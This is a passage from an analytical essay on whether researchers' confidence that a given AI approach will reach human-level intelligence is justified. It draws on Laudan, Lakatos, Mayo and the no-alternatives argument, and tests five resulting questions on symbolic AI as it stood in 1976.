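AlphaFold 3 shows that a specialised system can be extremely useful, but that is no evidence that hybrids will reach human level. To argue that they will, Marcus relies on cognitive science and on the errors LLMs keep making. He also says that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, which "ran out". But Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for roughly five decades, long enough for about a 30-million-fold increase. Scaling laws could also hold long enough for AI to reach human level, even if they eventually fail.

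Marcus has said more clearly than most which results would count against him. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering the basics of a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

Marcus's bet is a fair test of how soon AI will be able to do these tasks, but it doesn't test his claim about method. The bet allows any AI system, so if Marcus loses to an LLM that writes and runs programs, he can say that a hybrid won. A bet on method would first have to define what counts as symbolic, which AAAI's survey question did not do.

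Critics who cite an approach's present errors have strong evidence only if they can also explain why the same approach can't fix them. After the release of GPT-5, fchaubard declared text prediction with added reasoning "dead" as a route to human-level intelligence, partly because the largest models did badly on the second version of ARC-AGI. Within a year, the best system had nearly mastered that test.

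### Hassabis and the number of breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis gives reasons both for scaling and for looking beyond it. He has said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because the result will at least be a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspects that one or two more breakthroughs will be necessary, and DeepMind works on world models and reinforcement learning as well as on its Gemini LLMs. According to The Decoder, he said in May 2026 that AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Gemini, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

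A five-year forecast depends heavily on whether one breakthrough is needed or two. If advances as large as the transformer arrive at random, about once every seven years on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 51%, and the chance of at least two is 16%. Both figures are high estimates, because they assume that any advance of that size would be one of those needed.

Hassabis runs a laboratory that can switch approaches, so he could be confident in AGI and still have real doubts about LLMs. OpenAI has been narrowing its range of approaches. Brockman told an interviewer that it pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because the model belonged to a separate line of technology and computing power was limited. Staff at a laboratory with one main approach have more reason to hope that it is enough, and they are less likely to discover a better one.

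Hassabis has also suggested an unusually clear test of originality, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be very hard to explain without originality, but failure would be much weaker evidence against it, since far less text survives from before 1911 than training a modern model requires.

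### Why Hinton is a misleading example

People who defend an unpopular approach often mention Geoffrey Hinton. He began his doctorate in Edinburgh in 1972, when most of the field had given up on neural networks, and his supervisor urged him to work on something else. He reasoned that the brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections, so a machine should be able to learn the same way. Forty years later he and two students, one of them Sutskever, built AlexNet, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

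His story shows that a researcher can be right when nearly everyone disagrees, but not how often this happens, since people tell it only because he won. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost four decades with just as much conviction and a clear theory of why it would succeed, but it never reached human-level intelligence.

Suppose 100 researchers each defend an unpopular approach for decades, and two turn out to be right. If the public hears about both of them but only about five of the others, persistence will seem to succeed in two cases out of seven, or 29%, when the real rate is 2%. Sutskever is in an even worse position to judge, since he was trained by a researcher whose persistence succeeded.

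Hinton's record also shows that being right to persist with one idea is weak evidence that a researcher's next judgement will be right. In 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation, the method he had helped to make famous, and that researchers should throw it away and start again. He thought the brain did not learn that way. He later proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, a training method closer to what neurons might do, which fchaubard describes as still at an early stage. Nearly all the progress of the next decade came from backpropagation, so his trust in the brain, which had made him right about neural networks, seems to have misled him about how to train them.

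Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind, saying in 2023 that he had come to suspect that backpropagation in large digital networks is a better way of learning than the brain's.

### What the investments show

Press reports put the first funding rounds of LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence at about $1 billion each. Sutskever's SSI has raised far more. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its total at $7 billion, while Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion.

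SSI had no product and gave no public demonstration in its first two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), yet investors valued it at about $32 billion. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb". He says the work concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

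In August the investor Gavin Baker said the company would launch its first language model within about a week, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Globes reports speculation, based on rumour, that the model can update its own parameters as it reads, which would be a real advance in continual learning.

Investors can value SSI at $32 billion without much confidence that it will succeed. OpenAI's valuation reached $1.25 trillion in November, according to Mowshowitz. If success would make SSI worth that much and failure would make it worthless, an investor breaks even with a 2.6% chance of success. To earn an expected 20% a year over ten years, the investor needs about a 16% chance. The required chance is lower if the investor expects success to make SSI worth more, or thinks a big company would buy it before it failed. Meta tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. James Cham, a venture capitalist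 who had not invested in SSI, told The Wall Street Journal that it was "super-high risk" with a possibly enormous reward, and people who did invest could easily agree with him.

The Economist counted 29 such laboratories founded in two years, with $23 billion between them, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. They don't all have different approaches, and some aren't aiming at human-level AI. But if each had its own route and only one worked, their average chance of having the right one would be about 3%. Almost all the investors could therefore have backed the wrong approach, even if every one of them was behaving sensibly.

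Nvidia's stake in SSI, which Globes puts at about $5 billion, seems like better evidence because Nvidia invested after getting what the announcement called "rare access" to the research. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the money will let SSI increase its computation tenfold within a year. Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that SSI already had enough computation to convince itself and everyone else that its ideas were correct. Perhaps small experiments succeeded and he now wants to repeat them at scale, or perhaps they were less convincing than he had hoped. Nvidia also sells the chips, so it could recover part of its investment through SSI's purchases. If SSI spent $4 billion of the $5 billion on Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia would recover $3 billion at a 75% gross margin.

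Insiders sometimes reveal more by leaving, but their motives are mixed too. SSI's co-founder and first chief executive, Daniel Gross, went to Meta after Sutskever turned down its offer. Sutskever points out that Gross got a lot of cash by moving and that nobody else from SSI joined Meta. Gross knew what the research had achieved and still preferred Meta, which is mild evidence against a dramatic early breakthrough, but he might have made the same choice even if SSI had a 20% chance of success.

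Low spending is just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has planned its purchases of computation more cautiously than its largest rivals, and that Amodei says even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. This caution is consistent with his 90% confidence, because even if he were certain that the approach will reach human-level AI, Anthropic could go bankrupt by expecting it a year too soon. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If it buys data centres in the expectation of another tenfold year and that growth takes two years instead, revenue at the end of the first year will be only about a third of what it planned for, and it will still have to pay for the data centres on time.

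## Tests from philosophy of science for justified conviction

A scientist may spend years on an approach she expects to fail, so her work on an idea doesn't show that she believes it, just as Amodei's cautious spending is a poor guide to how confident he is. The philosopher Larry Laudan explained why this can be reasonable in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. According to Duerr and Fischer's *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which requires evidence, while pursuing it means developing it and trying it on new problems, which requires only that the work is worth doing. Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* (1990) gives the example of nineteenth-century chemists who used and developed John Dalton's atomic theory for decades while declining to accept it.

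Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals, according to von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990). If an old tradition has solved 100 problems and solves two more a year, while a new one has solved five and solves four more a year, a scientist can accept the old one and work on the new one. Von Eckardt criticises this rule, and it can't be applied to an idea too new to have a rate of progress.

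Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh what researchers might learn from a project against the resources it requires. On that basis, it can make sense to work on an approach that will probably fail. Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being sufficient to reach a goal and approach B, independently, has a 10% chance. If an approach is sufficient, each team working on it has a 50% chance of making it work within ten years. Nine teams already work on A and none on B. A tenth team on A would raise the chance that anyone reaches the goal by only 0.06 percentage points, because if A is sufficient, the other nine would almost certainly succeed anyway. The same team would raise that chance by two percentage points if it worked on B.

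Reasons that justify pursuit are often too weak to justify acceptance. Duerr and Fischer include analogy and simplicity among the reasons that can guide pursuit, and Sutskever's appeals to beauty and inspiration from the brain are similar. Laudan argues in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social* that a theory's wide scope is not a sign of its truth either, because a broad theory implies many narrower claims that are at least as probable as the theory itself. For example, "this approach will match people at all cognitive work" implies "this approach will match people at chess", so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. Route confidence is a form of acceptance, so it needs better support than a good reason to start work.

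### Lakatos on predictions and repairs

Advocates of an approach can nearly always explain away a failure. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such explanations in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Alan Musgrave. The test applies to a series of theories, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. Lakatos called the series progressive if each theory predicts something that earlier knowledge made unlikely and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if not.

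Astronomy provides two examples. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where he had said it would be. In 1859 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody found the second planet. Both repairs predicted something new, but only the first prediction came true. A repair that predicts nothing beyond the fault it was meant to fix is degenerating from the start.

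Lakatos also held that a failed prediction doesn't refute a theory until there is a better one. The better theory has to explain what the old one got right and make further predictions, some of which come true. This keeps young ideas from being abandoned too early, but it also means that an approach without serious rivals can never fail his test outright. He also set no deadline for an approach's predictions to come true. Treating a progressive record as a guarantee of reaching a distant goal would be the first step fallacy.

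In AI, the repairs are new components and training methods. Suppose engineers give a model a memory because it forgets its users' names. The repair is progressive if they also predict that the memory will let the model improve at an unfamiliar game over several weeks, and it does. If the memory only fixes the names, it is a patch. AI researchers make few such predictions. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that successes in deep learning usually come from exploratory experiments and seldom from confirming a prediction. Researchers can predict some regularities, such as the benefit of more computation, but mostly in settings similar to those where they have already seen them. A long list of successes may therefore include few that anyone predicted.

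### Mayo on severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argued in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. Suppose a program classifies 95 of 100 medical scans correctly. If 95 of the scans show healthy tissue, a program that always answers "healthy" would get the same score, so the result is no evidence that the program can find tumours. But if half the scans show tumours, a program that guessed would almost never get 95 right.

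In Mayo's view, a new prediction is valuable because it usually makes a test harder to pass. Some new predictions are still very safe, though, and an old fact can provide a severe test if nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known about the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915, and his theory had no number he could have adjusted to get the right answer.

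The severity of a test also depends on how many times people tried and what they chose to report. Suppose a weak system has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of 20 independent tasks. It has an 88% chance of succeeding at one or more, so a laboratory that reports only successes will probably have at least one to report.

Passing a severe test supports only the claim tested. Winning many chess games against strong players is excellent evidence that a program plays chess well, but a program with no other abilities could do the same. Laudan complains that statisticians recognise only two errors, accepting a false hypothesis and rejecting a true one. A scientist can also be wrong about how many kinds of phenomena a theory explains. People who infer from good results on a few tasks that an approach is sufficient for human-level intelligence could make a similar mistake about its scope.

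### The no alternatives argument

Sometimes scientists trust a theory largely because nobody has found another that works. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that this can be rational. Their proof uses four variables:

- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have searched hard for an alternative and have not found one.
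- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, including those nobody has thought of. Each must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
- D: the difficulty of the problem, which takes into account the scientists' ability and resources.

They assume five things about these variables:

1. For anyone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one is no further evidence about T.
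2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

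The theorem is that P(T given F) is then greater than P(T). A failed search makes it more likely that few alternatives exist, and if few exist, scientists are more likely to have already found the right theory. The result holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain.

How much the probability rises is a separate question. In this hypothetical example, the theory has a 50% chance of being adequate if there are few alternatives and a 10% chance if there are many. The four combinations of number of alternatives and difficulty are initially equally likely, so the theory starts with a 30% chance. The table gives the chance that a search finds no alternatives.

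| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 60% | 90% |
| Many alternatives | 10% | 80% |

A failed search for alternatives raises the theory's chance of being adequate only from 30% to 35%, but it raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 71%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may have found no alternative because the problem is too difficult for them. The failed search would raise the theory's chance to 44% if everyone knew that the problem was easy, but only to 31% if everyone knew that it was hard.

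Dawid and colleagues give the Higgs mechanism as an example. From the 1980s, physicists were confident that no alternative to it could explain their data, and in 2012 they found the Higgs boson. They were confident in the general mechanism rather than in any one of its many versions, much as a person can be confident in an approach to AI without knowing which system will succeed.

Critics have questioned both the proof and its importance. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the assumption that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and proves a more general theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects in an "empiricist note" that the argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only if people start with implausible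 beliefs about how many alternatives there are. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful field.

That reply depends on the field's record. Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives from how well similar theories have done, since a run of correct predictions would be surprising if many other theories fitted the data equally well. Particle physicists have such a record, but AI researchers have no comparable one for the claim that an approach is sufficient for human-level intelligence, because no approach has reached it yet.

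### Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a reason to expect searches for alternatives to fail even when good alternatives exist. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held. Darwin, for example, explained why children resemble their parents by supposing that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped both.

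An older argument concludes that today's theories are probably false simply because many successful past theories turned out to be. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks Stanford's version is richer because it also explains why science falls short. Stanford's cases suggest that scientists are often in the table's right-hand column, where a search usually finds nothing whether there are few alternatives or many, so a failed search is very weak evidence that there are few.

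### Why the argument can reverse in engineering

The fourth assumption is reasonable in science. Two theories that make conflicting predictions can't both agree with all future observations, so each extra alternative is a threat to the theory being considered. But two approaches to building a machine can both work, as piston engines and jet engines both power aircraft. A goal that many approaches can reach is probably easy, which improves each approach's chances.

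Finding no rivals to an approach can be evidence against it. Suppose there are ten possible approaches to a goal, and it is equally likely that six of them would work or that only one would. An approach picked at random has a 35% chance of working. Suppose also that the chance that nobody has found a serious rival to the leading approach is 20% if six would work and 80% if only one would. Finding no rival then lowers the probability that six would work from 50% to 20%, and the leading approach's chance of working from 35% to 20%.

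The argument still supports a more limited conclusion. If one of the approaches people have tried reaches human-level intelligence, it will probably be the one without serious rivals. But the chance that any of them reaches it may be low.

### Five questions

Together, these ideas suggest five questions to ask about an approach before it reaches its goal:

- Has it made risky predictions that came true?
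- Can its advocates name a result that would count against it?
- Are its known gaps closing by its own methods?
- How hard have people tried the rivals?
- Does its success extend beyond the tasks its developers tuned it for?

The questions about risky predictions and gaps come mostly from Lakatos. Severe testing is the reason to ask what result would count against the approach, and to look at tasks its developers didn't prepare for. How much evidence a failed search provides depends on the answer to the question about rivals.

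### Symbolic AI in 1976

Symbolic AI was about twenty years old when Newell and Simon published their Turing lecture in March 1976. A careful reader could have used the lecture and what critics had already published to answer all five questions.

**Risky predictions.** Newell and Simon made several risky predictions in 1957, and most had failed by their 1967 deadline. Even by 1976, no computer had become chess champion or discovered an important new theorem. Their prediction about psychology did best, since they could report in the lecture that symbol-manipulating models dominated research on problem solving and long-term memory. But that prediction was about which theories psychologists would adopt, so it could come true without any machine becoming intelligent. The programs that imitated human problem solving were not severe tests either, because they were partly based on recordings of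 people solving such problems.

**A result that would count against the approach.** Newell and Simon admitted that their hypothesis could be false but did not describe evidence that would refute it. They also said rival psychological theories were vague enough to be reinterpreted as information processing and absorbed into the hypothesis. If advocates can absorb a rival theory this way, its success won't count against the hypothesis.

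Newell and Simon made a riskier claim about chess. Chess programs sometimes examined a million branches, whereas a grandmaster seldom explores more than a hundred. They concluded that playing good chess by brute force looked much less promising than it once had, and called this one of the important findings of chess research. Unlike their general hypothesis, this judgement could be refuted by a single strong brute-force program.

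**Known gaps.** Some gaps were closing, as programs were getting better at chess and working in more domains. But the lecture acknowledged that few programs performed at a professional level, and that programs for vision, speech or movement were nowhere near human level. The methods it described for controlling search usually only postponed the combinatorial explosion.

The proposed remedy was to give programs much more knowledge. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises around 50,000 patterns, and admitted that experience with such systems was still extremely limited. A reader could have calculated that a programmer who wrote and checked ten patterns a day would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years, for chess alone. Arthur Samuel's checkers player, one of the two expert-level programs the lecture singled out, needed less of this work because it adjusted its own scoring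 rules as it played, so it was a success for machine learning as much as for written knowledge.

**Rivals.** Hardly anyone had tried rival approaches. The lecture counted the lack of competitors as evidence, but it discussed only psychological theories and did not mention neural networks. Few people had tested Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks. With so little searching done, people would probably have found no competitors even if many existed.

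The lack of rivals was also better evidence for the hypothesis's claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence than for its claim that they are sufficient. If nobody can think of another way to explain intelligence, that is some reason to think symbol systems are necessary, but much weaker evidence that anyone can organise one to be as intelligent as a person.

There was very little **success beyond the tuned tasks**. According to the lecture itself, every major new undertaking needed substantial effort to build a system for it. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver used the same search method on about eleven kinds of task, but people had to describe the possible situations, the permitted moves and the differences that mattered for each one.

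Describing a problem well can remove most of the search for a solution. In one of the lecture's examples, someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing corners are the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. Newell and Simon wrote that how a system could set up a suitable description for itself was "still very much on the frontier" of research.

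A reader in 1976 therefore had good reason to pursue symbolic AI, which was progressing faster than any rival, but not to accept that it was sufficient for human-level intelligence.

### Which questions would have helped

With hindsight, the clearest warning came from asking whether the approach worked on tasks it hadn't been tuned for. Expert systems and Cyc later failed largely because people still had to supply the knowledge for each new area. It was also a good warning that nobody could say what result would show that "organised further" had failed.

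The question about known gaps could have misled people in 1976. The gap in chess was visibly closing, and it did close, but the programs became no more general. Deep Blue still used heuristic search, but it examined around 200 million positions a second, far more brute force than Newell and Simon had thought promising. The knowledge gap also seemed to be closing, because DENDRAL was already useful to chemists. The question is more helpful when it is about the gap between a collection of skills and general intelligence, which in 1976 was the inability to set up an unfamiliar problem.

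Failed predictions were a sound reason to doubt the whole approach but a poor guide to particular tasks. For example, a reader who concluded from them that computers would never play championship chess would have been wrong. The answer to the question about rivals depended on its wording. Asking only whether any rival had done better would have been reassuring, even though the lack of rivals meant little because people had not tried hard to develop them.

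Symbolic AI is not a severe test of the five questions, however, because anyone who chooses the questions today already knows how symbolic AI turned out. Neural networks are a useful check because in 1976 they would have done worse than symbolic AI on nearly every question, yet they went on to do much of what symbolic AI researchers had promised. At the time, the Navy's promises about neural networks had not come true, researchers had no widely known way past the limits of a single layer, and the networks had succeeded only on simple patterns.

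These questions can be used to judge whether conviction is justified at a given time, but not which approach will eventually do best. In 1976, nobody had enough evidence to be convinced that either symbolic AI or neural networks would be sufficient for human-level intelligence. Under Laudan's rule, nearly every researcher would have worked on symbolic AI. The calculation about the tenth team would have justified keeping a few on neural networks, even if they expected to fail.
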